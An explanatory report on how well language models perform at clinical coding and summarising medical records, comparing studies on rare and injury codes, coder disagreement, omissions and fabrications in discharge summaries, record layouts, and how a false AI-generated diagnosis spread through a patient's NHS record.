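The South Australian coding tool shows a similar weakness on a public health system's own records. Malycha and colleagues report that, excluding dialysis, the tool had a precision of 65% and a recall of 56%, so it missed about 44% of the codes that people had assigned. It identified the exact main diagnosis about 52% of the time.

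### Rare codes and linked codes

An overall score can hide how a system does on uncommon diagnoses, because a few hundred common codes account for most code assignments. Researchers can pool all assignments into one F1 score, which mostly reflects the common codes, or score each code separately and average the results, which gives a rare disease the same weight as high blood pressure. Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding*, reviewed 24 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found the averaged score consistently lower in studies that reported both. They rated only seven of the studies as high quality. They also found language models less consistent than systems that combined several older kinds of neural network, but their review ends in 2025 and includes none of the current models.

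Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, separated rare codes from linked ones. They compared three designs on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a large public database of US hospital records:

- A **classifier**, PLM-ICD, learned from the database's past records to score every code it knew against each note. It generates no text.
- A **fixed workflow**, CodeSeeker, used a language model in four set steps: analyse the note, locate candidate codes, assign them and verify them.
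- A **free agent** used a language model that could search the official index, code book and guidelines in any order, with nine search and checking tools.

They drew 150 notes with equal numbers from three bands of rarity, where "rare" meant up to 100 appearances in the classifier's training records. A separate set of 153 notes contained injuries and their causes, the kind of coding in the wrist example. These are the F1 scores, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model:

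| System | All codes: rare | Uncommon | Common | Injury and cause codes: rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Fixed workflow | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Free agent | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The fixed workflow was the best system for rare codes but almost useless for injuries, a weakness that its overall F1 score did not reveal. Its search step retrieved codes for what the note described, so it would not search for "place of occurrence" when a note described a broken wrist. After assigning the fracture code, the workflow could not go back and look for the companion codes.

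The free agent could go back, which helped, but it still missed most of the linked codes. In 66% to 86% of the misses, depending on the type of code, no search had returned the right one. Once the agent had found the base code, it usually got the final letter right. The old classifier did at least as well as the agent on injuries, probably because it had learned which codes this hospital's coders tended to add. The test had only 480 such codes, so the differences between the agent and the classifier are uncertain for the rare and uncommon bands.

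When Yock and colleagues took away Claude Opus's access to the reference books, the share of common injury and cause codes it found fell from 24% to under 3%. On the main set of notes, its F1 for rare codes fell by about half.

The agent's software rejected any code that a search had not returned, which kept out invented codes but not wrong ones. Each of six language models had looked up between 74% and 95% of its wrong codes in the code book before submitting them. The models could see that these codes existed and what they meant, but wrongly decided that the patient's record justified them. Of the codes that Claude Opus submitted, 56% matched the hospital's.

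Some of these mismatches are debatable. One patient with abdominal pain had a discharge diagnosis of colitis "vs" appendicitis. The agent looked up the inpatient rule on uncertain diagnoses and correctly coded both. It also coded sleep apnoea, which the notes listed as a past condition. That code counted as an error because the hospital's coders had left it out, though Yock and colleagues consider the agent's reasoning defensible.

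### When two coders disagree

Scoring a model against one set of codes assumes that competent coders would all produce that set. Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon checked this in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, using 110 outpatient notes from a public dataset that two teams had coded independently. The teams agreed on 73% of the codes, measured as the number of codes both teams assigned divided by the number that either assigned. For example, if one team assigns three codes and the other assigns the same three plus a fourth, agreement is 75%.

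Two clinical coders then audited every code from both teams. They accepted 90% of one team's codes and 86% of the other's. When the researchers removed the rejected codes, agreement rose only to 77%, so the remaining disagreement was over codes the auditors had accepted. For one note, the teams had no codes in common. They chose different codes for the patient's constipation, and one team added a code for having no COVID-19 vaccination while the other added one for quadriplegia. An auditor found all four codes defensible.

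Shing and colleagues call the systematic part of this disagreement "coding style", meaning a team's or hospital's habits about what to code and how much evidence to require. They described each dataset's style on ten scales. One runs from coding only the main complaint to coding every documented problem, and another measures how readily a coder infers a diagnosis from test results. A language model estimated each dataset's position on the scales from records that people had already coded. The researchers then added the resulting description to the prompt and had Claude Opus 4.8 code other records from the same source.

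| Records | F1, no style given | F1, matching style | F1, told to code as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 |
| Outpatient summaries of conversations | 44.5 | 59.1 | 35.2 |
| Public outpatient notes, first team's codes | 47.7 | 69.6 | 50.7 |
| Public outpatient notes, second team's codes | 45.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 |
| Inpatient discharge summaries (MIMIC-IV) | 48.8 | 46.1 | 10.7 |

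Matching the source's coding style raised F1 by up to 26 points on outpatient records. On the records that gained most, an instruction to code as little as possible accounted for 22 of the 26 points. Much of what the model lacked there was the information that this source's coders list very few conditions.

The style description did not help on inpatient records, which averaged 14.5 codes, compared with 2.3 for outpatient records. Shing and colleagues suspect that their scales, designed around outpatient notes, could not describe coders who list almost everything. Most of the errors on long inpatient records may also be real mistakes, which no style description would fix, and the study's data can't show which explanation is right.

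Differences in style explain part of the gap between a model's score and 100. If one human team's codes were the answer key, a second team with average agreement of 73% would score an F1 of roughly 73 to 84, depending on how the agreement varies from note to note. With matching style, the model scored about 66 to 70 on the same notes, considerably closer to a human team than to its own unprompted score.

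Differences in coding style can't explain all of the model's remaining mismatches, because it scored near zero on injuries and got the main diagnosis wrong about half the time. The auditors reviewed only the human teams' codes, so nobody knows how many of the model's codes they would have accepted. In the Vals AI test, where two coders had agreed on a single answer, models still missed whole categories of disease.

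Matching a hospital's style also means copying its faults. Shing and colleagues note that some habits come close to breaking the rules, such as coding a diagnosis that the doctor recorded only as probable, and that they measure such habits without endorsing them. A higher F1 score after this kind of adjustment shows that the model agrees better with the local coders, but not that those coders were right.

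### How often people get it wrong

Human coders make enough mistakes that a fair comparison with automated coding must include their error rate. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* cites agreement between coders as low as 60–80% on complex cases and error rates from 3% to 30%.

Official audits in Scandinavia found higher error rates in some specialties. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sweden's health board found 22% of main diagnoses in hospital cancer care were wrong. Norway's auditor general found a rate of up to 40% for lung diseases in a selection of 2017 records. Junior doctors and medical secretaries do much of the coding in these countries, so the figures may not apply to US or British hospitals, which employ trained coders.

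Clinicians did only slightly better than a commercial program on a narrower task. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians and the program attach SNOMED CT codes to diagnoses from British outpatient letters. The diagnoses were already in a list, so neither the clinicians nor the program had to search a letter for them. A panel found the program's codes acceptable in about 90% of cases.

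An error rate from an audit and an F1 score from a benchmark measure different things on different records, so these figures don't show that software has caught up with human coders. A useful comparison would have independent auditors judge human and machine codes for the same patients without knowing which were which.

### Missing codes and surplus codes

Models miss codes and also add ones that don't belong, and which error is more common appears to depend on the type of record. On long inpatient records, they mostly miss codes. In Yock and colleagues' main test, the free agent with Claude Opus found only about half of the common codes, and about two thirds of the common codes it submitted were right. On short outpatient notes, a model can list too many codes. In Shing and colleagues' test, telling the model to code as little as possible raised F1 on three of the four outpatient sets, which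 suggests that it had been adding codes that the human coders left out.

Some coding errors are near misses, where the model picks a code close to the correct one. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes I11.0, hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, when the correct code is I11.9, the same disease without heart failure. With a simple prompt, the best model in the study, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored an F1 of 43 when only exact codes counted and 54 when codes only had to match two levels higher in the hierarchy. The researchers also tested a checking step that gathers neighbouring codes from the official hierarchy and has a model pick the one that fits the note best. It improved F1 by up to 16 points for one older, smaller model. This step can fix a near miss, but it can't add a diagnosis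 the model overlooked, because it only checks codes the model has already proposed.

Past medical history can lead models to assign surplus codes. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested coding models on discharge summaries from two Taiwanese hospitals and found that adding the history section to a model's input improved its score more than adding any other section. They warn that the section mixes active conditions with old ones, so a model relying on it may code illnesses that played no part in the current stay. Because codes affect payment, a surplus diagnosis can lead to the hospital being overpaid.

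Yet some of the extra codes that software assigns are real diagnoses that human coders missed. The poster *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity* (Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo) compared commercial coding software with human coders on 18,515 stays in 2025 at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium. The two sets of codes led to the same payment group in 10,312 stays, or 56%. Twenty-five professional coders then reviewed 2,563 stays in which the software's codes implied a sicker patient. They confirmed many of the additional diagnoses, though the poster gives no percentage. It concludes that the software alone is unreliable and that human coding alone is incomplete.

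The coders reviewed only stays where the software rated severity higher, so the study could find only one kind of error. If they had also reviewed stays where it rated severity lower, they could have seen what the software missed. Reviewing only the higher-rated stays makes the software look good at finding diagnoses and gives little evidence of how complete its coding is.

### Trials with working coders

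Most hospitals that use these tools have a coder review the suggestions, so in practice it matters more whether coders do better with the software than without it. Dai and colleagues ran the largest trial comparing the two, at a medical centre in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, over 13 weeks in late 2024. Ten certified coders rotated weekly between manual coding and help from one of three models, and the analysis covered 10,688 discharge summaries. The coders knew when they had AI help but not which model supplied it.

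All three models made coding significantly faster than manual work. The time saved did not track accuracy, however:

| Model | F1 on the trial's records | F1 at a second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| HAN, an older neural network | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| PubMedGPT-2, a small language model | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| BioMistral, a larger medical language model | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| BioMistral with further training changes and all note sections | 0.78 | 0.64 |

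Coders saved the most time with PubMedGPT-2, although BioMistral was far more accurate. Even with HAN, whose suggestions were mostly wrong or incomplete, coding was faster than manual coding. Some of the time saved may come from having a list to edit, or from differences between weeks that the researchers did not adjust for. A hospital therefore can't infer from faster coding that the suggestions are good.

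The article's abstract states that AI assistance maintained accuracy, but the trial didn't compare the accuracy of the coders' final codes with and without help. The F1 scores measure how well each model's own output matched the codes in the hospital's records. Those codes came from coders who often saw AI suggestions. By December, they were using AI help on 91% of summaries. If a coder accepted a doubtful suggestion, it would enter the records and be scored as a correct answer for the model.

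Chomutare and colleagues did measure the accuracy of the final codes, but in a much smaller trial. Fifteen coders, nurses and doctors in Sweden and Norway each coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries online, half of them with a tool that suggested five to seven codes. The notes came from a digestive disease department, and the tool covered only 415 codes, so the task was far easier than full coding. A senior coder set the correct codes.

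| Notes | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer (about 300 words) | 62% | 67% | 46% less (median saving 123 seconds) |
| Shorter (about 170 words) | 60% | 70% | No significant change |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and with 300 coded notes the trial was too small to detect a modest improvement. Participants volunteered from a pool of more than 100 invited people, and they probably liked new technology more than most. Without help, the participants, most of them experienced, matched the senior coder's answer only about 60% of the time, even on a short list of codes from one department. Either they made many mistakes or the answers were more debatable than a single answer key allows.

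Earlier trials found different benefits. Chomutare and colleagues cite a Taiwanese tool that raised coders' median F1 from 0.83 to 0.92 without saving time, and another system that coded about 100 times faster than people but scored an F1 of only about 0.61. Their own results suggest that note length explains some of the difference in time saved. A list of suggested codes helps most on long notes, because a coder can find the diagnosis in a short note just as quickly without it.

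### Moving to a second hospital

For the second column of F1 scores in the Taiwanese table, Dai and colleagues ran the same models, without retraining, on records from a hospital in Taitung, on the other side of the island. The F1 score of BioMistral's best version fell from 0.78 to 0.64, and every other model lost accuracy too. The worst case was BERT, an older language model, whose precision dropped from 0.88 to 0.14. Both hospitals used the same document standard and code set, which are better conditions for transferring a model than many hospitals could expect.

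The researchers traced the loss to several differences between the hospitals. Doctors in Kaohsiung usually put every codable diagnosis in the discharge diagnosis section, while those in Taitung spread the relevant details across the notes. Taitung also used many more Z codes, which often depend on the reason for a visit or the treatment plan and may not appear in the list of diagnoses. The training records ended in March 2021, so the model never produced codes that became common later, such as Z86.16 for a personal history of COVID-19.

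Shing and colleagues found a sharper drop for PLM-ICD, the classifier trained on MIMIC-IV. It scored an F1 of 50 on inpatient notes from that database, but between 11 and 30 on the four outpatient sets. Claude Opus 4.8, with no training on any of the sources and no description of their style, scored between 29 and 48 on the same four sets. General models seem to perform better across sites than models trained at one site, though they start without knowing any hospital's habits. Accuracy at one hospital is a poor guide to accuracy at another.

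Even at the same hospital, accuracy can change when the coding system is updated. Dai and colleagues had to end their trial early, before every coder had spent equal time with each model, because Taiwan moved to a new version of ICD-10-CM.

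## What do machine-written record summaries leave out or invent?

A doctor can check a summary for fabrications by searching the source for each statement, but two careful doctors may disagree about whether a missing fact mattered enough to count as an omission. Reviewers usually find more omissions than fabrications, and some omissions happen before the model starts writing.

### From a long record to one page

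Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, describe a pipeline they built around GPT-4 for a group of five London hospitals. Software collects the documents from a patient's stay, strips out formatting, sorts them by time and joins them into one text. GPT-4 could take in up to 128,000 tokens (pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word), and some records were longer than that and had to be split and condensed.

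The last column of this table returns to the invented patient with pneumonia and newly found diabetes.

| Step | What happens | What her summary could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Select | The pipeline leaves out some nursing notes and ward meeting entries, which doctors considered less useful | A nurse's note that metformin made her vomit |
| Split | A program cuts an overlong text into five overlapping pieces | The link between her high glucose and the diagnosis, if they land in different pieces |
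| Condense | The model removes repeated information from each piece | A second glucose result that looks like a repeat of the first |
| Merge and write | Software joins the pieces, and the model fills in a template | The diabetes itself, if the model treats it as a side issue to the pneumonia |

GPT-4's default content filter also blocked prompts with language it classified as violent, so some patients had no summary until the researchers changed the settings. Notes about assaults are likely to trigger such a block, although a missing summary is easy to notice.

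In the final test, four resident doctors rated nine summaries. They would have signed eight with at most minor changes, and they found the account of the hospital stay accurate in seven. Nine cases are too few to give an error rate. The doctors checked the summaries against the notes given to the model, so their comparison text also lacked any fact that appeared only in an excluded note.

### Notes that never reach the model

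Epic, a large American vendor of electronic health record software, has built a chart summary tool into its product. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues studied it at UC San Diego Health in 2024 (*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 2026). The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined, or about 6,000 words. One physician complained that this limit had restricted a summary to two notes. The tool used the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and current models accept far more text.

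Larger models haven't removed the problem, because the software around them still determines what they receive. In August 2026, researchers at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York released a preprint on another Epic tool, which summarises inpatient records. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science goes too far in calling this cherry-picking, because hospital notes repeat one another and a small share of them can contain a much larger share of the facts. But the summaries will miss any fact that appears only in the notes the tool skipped.

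Summaries can also omit information because the model never received it. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested an Epic tool that drafts discharge summaries at a Dutch academic hospital. The tool passed all the selected notes to GPT-4o without cutting any, but laboratory results, vital signs and imaging findings reached the model only if someone had mentioned them in a note. If the pneumonia patient's glucose readings were in the results table and no note mentioned them, the model would have had no way to report them.

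### Why one study finds 1% and another 42%

Models also drop and invent facts when they have the whole source. Two 2025 studies reported fabrication rates that differ almost thirtyfold, mainly because one calculated the rate per sentence and the other per summary.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) examined 450 clinical notes that a model wrote from transcripts of 25 mock GP consultations, using 18 different set-ups. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) examined summaries that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote from the doctor's note for each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Two emergency doctors checked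 the results.

| | Asgari and colleagues | Williams and colleagues (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of counting | Sentence | Whole summary |
| Fabrication | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 42 of 100 summaries |
| Omission | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) | 47 of 100 summaries |

The notes in the first study averaged 12,999 ÷ 450, or about 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, the chance that a note contained at least one would be:

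1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35

So a rate of 1.47% per sentence could mean that about a third of the notes contained a fabrication. The actual share was probably somewhat lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same notes. It was at most 42%, the share if all 191 fabrications were in different notes. The two studies' results are therefore much closer than their headline figures suggest.

The omission rate of 3.45% is even easier to misread because its denominator is every sentence in the transcript, including small talk. A chattier consultation would lower the rate without improving the note. The 450 notes had 1,712 omissions, or 3.8 per note. Most were minor, but 286 could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 84 of the fabrications. That is about 64 serious omissions and 19 serious fabrications per 100 notes.

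These averages include some poor set-ups. The best prompt produced one serious fabrication and ten serious omissions in 25 notes. In another set-up, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This set-up produced 25 serious fabrications and 47 serious omissions, compared with 4 and 24 for a similar prompt without the extraction step. An intermediate step that looks like a safeguard can add errors, which is a reason to separately test the condensing step in pipelines like the London one.

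Asgari and six colleagues all work for Tortus AI, a London company, and they tested the company's own pipeline. The company benefits from a low published error rate. However, the checking was thorough, and the paper reports the set-ups that failed as well as those that worked.

But the 42% figure also needs a downward adjustment. The San Francisco researchers used notes that software had stripped of identifying details, and GPT-4 often filled the gaps with guesses. These guesses account for 15 of its 48 fabrications, including the worst one, a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke" for a patient with a migraine. A hospital summarising its own complete notes would not have such gaps. Without these 15, at least 27 of the 100 summaries would still contain a fabrication. Most of the other fabrications were routine-sounding plans, such as a follow-up appointment with a specialist that nobody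 had arranged.

GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, fabricating information in 64 summaries. Both models are now several generations old, but the finding on omissions is still informative because each summary covered a single note of about 800 words. GPT-4 had the whole note and still left out relevant information in 47 summaries, most often an abnormal finding from the physical examination.

The Mount Sinai researchers used a third unit, the single factual statement. They had software break the summaries into these statements and compare each one with the record. In 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven per summary. The result deserves attention because the summaries came from a tool in a live EHR, but it depends on an automated detector. Physicians had checked the detector on only five summaries, where its labels matched theirs on about 97% of 295 statements. If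 all its mistakes were false alarms, the flagged share would fall from about 12% to about 9%.

When the same tool generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 38% of 385 pairs, so two clinicians could work from different accounts of the same patient. Some differences would be legitimate if new notes arrived between the two runs.

### What doctors object to in real charts

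Kahl and colleagues asked ten emergency and primary care physicians to try the Epic tool on recent patient records and comment on the results. The physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries, and two reviewers sorted these by theme:

| Theme | Number of comments |
|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant content | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Limits on the amount of text | 27 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
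| Fabricated or wrong information | 5 |

These are counts of what physicians chose to write down, so they can't give an error rate. They probably understate omissions, since a physician has to know or look up a fact to see that it is missing. One physician noticed that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was mentioned in one of the notes the tool had summarised. The vendor's form recorded a simple positive or negative verdict, and physicians described faults in their comments on some summaries they had marked as positive.

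One of the five wrong statements concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the heart's outflow valve. Kahl and colleagues describe this error inconsistently. In their discussion, the tool changed "moderate" to "severe", but according to the physician's comment they quote, the cardiologist had written "severe" and the summary gave "moderate". The comment is more direct evidence, and the error it describes is more dangerous, because severe stenosis often requires a new valve while moderate stenosis usually requires monitoring. Either word would look normal in this context, so a reader would have no reason to question it.

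In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital physicians used a summary tool that ran on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the physicians used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges and that missing details were still the chief concern.

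### How doctors' own summaries compare

Doctors often write discharge summaries in a hurry, from notes by many colleagues, and the results can be poor. Researchers in London compared 645 AI drafts with 649 summaries that doctors had written, all from real hospital stays in 2022 and 2023. The drafts came from GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model. Imperial College London describes how 12 doctors who regularly write such summaries rated them without knowing which were which. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, gives the scores for potential harm:

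| Rating | AI drafts | Doctors' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to sign with no or minor changes | 92% | 70% |
| Harm score of 3 or more for missing or incorrect information | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Harm score of 3 or more for the follow-up plan | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The AI drafts did better on every measure, but neither group's results are reassuring. More than a quarter of the AI drafts had a harm score of 3 or more for missing or incorrect information, yet the doctors refused to sign only 8%, so they must have found at least 18% of the drafts acceptable despite such a score. Minor corrections may have fixed some of these, but only if the doctor made them.

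The study has limits. It compared summaries from two different groups of patients, so the results depend on those groups being similar. Half the patients stayed three days or less, but selecting and condensing information matter most for long, complicated stays. The doctors also rated old cases at their own pace, not during a working shift.

Other comparisons favour the models less:

- **San Francisco.** *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared AI and physician versions for 100 inpatient stays of three to six days. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports no significant difference in overall quality. The AI versions were more concise and less comprehensive.
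- **New York.** Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, tested an Epic tool on 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone. Residents changed less of the AI drafts than of the human ones, but senior physicians found more errors in the AI drafts, as Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports.
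- **The Netherlands.** Mehri and colleagues had eight clinicians rate 292 pairs without knowing the source. The AI versions scored as high for correctness, lower for completeness and higher for conciseness. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%.

The Dutch AI summaries averaged 124 words and the doctors' averaged 204, which helps explain the difference in completeness. Twenty of the AI summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of these left out the course of the illness. The reviewers found no fabrications, but without the full patient record they could spot only implausible statements and contradictions between the two versions. They could not check plausible statements or notice facts missing from both versions.

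The quality of the human summaries may explain much of the difference between London and the Netherlands. Mehri and colleagues could include only the 300 of 1,065 patients discharged that week whose doctors had finished a discharge letter. Letters finished so soon may have been better than average. A hospital therefore needs to rate its own doctors' summaries before it can tell whether a tool would improve them.

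### One medication list, four layouts

A pipeline that feeds FHIR data to a model has to turn it into text first, and the layout can change the result as much as the choice of model. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, tested this on 200 synthetic patients. The task was to list each patient's active medicines from a history that also contained old prescriptions. Each model received the same history in four layouts:

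- **Raw JSON** is the nested computer format in which FHIR data normally travels, with a status field in every prescription.
- **Table** has one row per prescription, with the status in a column.
- **Narrative** has one sentence per medicine, with the active medicines first under their own heading.
- **Timeline** has one line per prescription, from oldest to newest.

These are the average F1 scores:

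| Model | Raw JSON | Table | Narrative | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.874 |

Changing only the layout raised Mistral's score by 19 points. The narrative layout has an advantage partly because the software that writes it has already separated active medicines from old ones. The largest model didn't need the medicines separated in advance and did best with raw JSON, although the differences between its top three layouts were small. A fifth model, BioMistral-7B, had been trained on medical papers but not on following instructions, and it produced nothing usable with any layout.

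Llama-3.3-70B's timeline result is worrying in a different way. The model scored zero for 25 patients. Software could not read two of those answers, but the other 23 were properly formatted lists without a single correct medicine. An empty list would also score zero, and a program that received one would treat the patient as taking no medicines.

Omissions outnumbered fabrications here as well. Pator states that precision was higher than recall in all 20 combinations of model and layout, but the published scores show this in 15, with ties in the other five. The smaller models rarely listed more than seven to ten medicines, however many the patient took. Patients on many medicines are most at risk from a missing entry, but averaging across 200 patients with a median of five medicines mostly hides these omissions.

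Pator counted a medicine as correct only if the model copied its name exactly, so some of the errors are differences in spelling. The records were also synthetic and tidier than real hospital records. Newer commercial models may be less sensitive to layout. A hospital can easily check by running its own data through two or three layouts before choosing one.

### Summaries that only software reads

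Doctors judged the summaries in nearly all of these studies, but pipelines also pass summaries to other programs. One program may extract diagnoses from a discharge summary for a registry, and another may use an old summary as the source for a new one. In the London pipeline, for example, GPT-4 both wrote and used the condensed text, and the doctors rated only the final summary.

Counts of fabrications and omissions are useful whether a person or a program reads the summary, but ratings of its potential harm, or of whether a doctor would sign it, depend on a human reader. A person can notice something odd, open the chart or phone the ward, while a program won't check unless someone has built that in. It would treat an invented rheumatology appointment as real and a missing diagnosis as the absence of the disease. It could also act on a false diagnosis, as happened in London with a patient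 who did not have diabetes. Low average harm scores, like the 0.57 out of 7 in Williams and colleagues' study, are therefore weak evidence about summaries that feed other software.

The value of conciseness also depends on whether a person or a program uses the summary. The Dutch clinicians credited the AI summaries for being shorter, which helps busy readers, but a program that extracts data only gets fewer facts from a shorter summary.

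Studies that check specific fields come closer to what a program needs. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 1,900 German reports of stroke procedures in which doctors remove a clot with a catheter, then tested them on 100 more. The summaries should include how many times the doctors passed the catheter through the blockage. The model that gave this number most often did so in 56 summaries and was right in 23 of them. Another gave it in 38 and was right in 29.

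Most of the models had almost identical automatic scores for how closely their summaries resembled the radiologist's own, so the scores would not have revealed this difference. In one example, the patient had a small bleed during the procedure, but the models left it out and stated that there had been no complications. A reviewer might count that as an omission, but a registry would record that the patient had no complications.

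A nursing handover tool at hospitals in Taiwan used a language model to extract vital signs, and it sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded, according to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*. The developers tightened the prompt and had nurses confirm every note, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. The tool now copies vital signs directly from the record and uses the model only to summarise narrative text such as radiology reports.

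Neither kind of study counts errors that were already in the notes. If a doctor recorded the wrong diagnosis years ago, a summary that repeats it matches its source and scores as correct. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a dataset for measuring how often models pass on false medical claims. Such a test matters more when the summary goes to another program, because a doctor who knows the patient may recognise the mistake.

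## How does one wrong entry spread to other systems?

A healthy man in his mid-20s in London received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the mistake to an entry in the man's medical record.

The patient's family doctor's practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that processes incoming documents and suggests codes and a summary to staff. The entry, labelled as generated by Annie, appeared around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It listed chest pain and breathlessness, likely from angina, along with type 2 diabetes and several medicines with their doses, but did not mention tonsillitis. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

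| Step | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Annie produced the false diagnoses | The label on the entry, which *Fortune* magazine saw |
| Review | A member of staff noticed the errors and corrected them | Statement by an NHS representative |
| Filing | The same person, distracted, saved the original version | The same statement |
| Invitation | The screening programme wrote to the patient | The letter; its link to the entry is presumed |
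| Discovery | A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test, and the two looked through the record | The patient's account |

The entry's details resemble an invented sample letter. Perhaps the tool received little usable text and the model wrote a typical hospital letter instead, but Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions and the cause remains unknown. The entry very likely led to the invitation, since the man had no diabetes, but Nolan reports no confirmation from the screening programme.

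Matthew Noble, the doctor who spoke for the NHS, called the incident a one-off human error and stressed that a person reviews every document before filing. Another NHS worker replied that such errors are fairly inevitable when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both accounts can be true, since the reviewer caught the false diagnoses and the check failed only when the wrong version was saved, but the same mistake would have done little harm if the tool's first draft had been roughly correct.

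### Codes that set off other actions

The UK invites everyone aged 12 or over with type 1 or type 2 diabetes to eye screening every year or two. Screening on that scale depends on software that selects patients by their recorded diagnosis. The software needs only a diabetes code, which doesn't show how it got into the record.

If the London invitation did come from the false entry, this step removed the clearest sign of the error. Almost any reader would have doubted a letter from Health City, but a diabetes code taken from that letter looks the same as one from a real hospital.

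Missing codes have effects too. If the discharge letter for the woman with pneumonia leaves out her new diabetes, her family doctor's system will have no diabetes code for her, and the software will never select her for screening. Unlike the London patient, who received a letter he could question, she would receive nothing.

### Copying without a model

Wrong entries spread through records long before hospitals used language models. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier notes. About half of the duplicated text came from a different author.

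*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examines the accuracy of copied text in one American intensive care unit. A reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 notes by resident doctors against test results, medication records and orders. The notes contained 521 errors, about three each, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Nearly half of the notes included text from another author.

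Copying did not necessarily cause all of these errors. Most were omissions, such as a plan that didn't mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving, and a doctor typing a new plan could also have forgotten it. The reviewer checked only copied text, so the study can't show how much worse it was than typed text.

The hospital's EHR stores the origin of each character in a note, so the reviewer could highlight what doctors had copied. But a language model rewords its source, so a search for the original sentence won't find the reworded versions. Unless the pipeline also stores a provenance tag, a reader who doubts a statement in a summary may have to search the whole record for its origin.

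### Summaries that build on earlier summaries

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether a false diagnosis survives when one model reads what another has written. They used notes from 300 hospital stays that predate language models. One model rewrote a passage in the notes and added, as a possibility, a diagnosis that the record did not support. A second model then wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary from those notes. For comparison, it also summarised a version with the same rewritten passage but no added diagnosis.

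The main model repeated the added false diagnosis in 24.6% of summaries when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Most of the false diagnoses therefore did not reappear in the summaries, but standard quality scores for the summaries did not change when one did.

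A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of the 14 had carried over, and the clinician rated five of those seven as likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. The sample is too small to estimate a rate.

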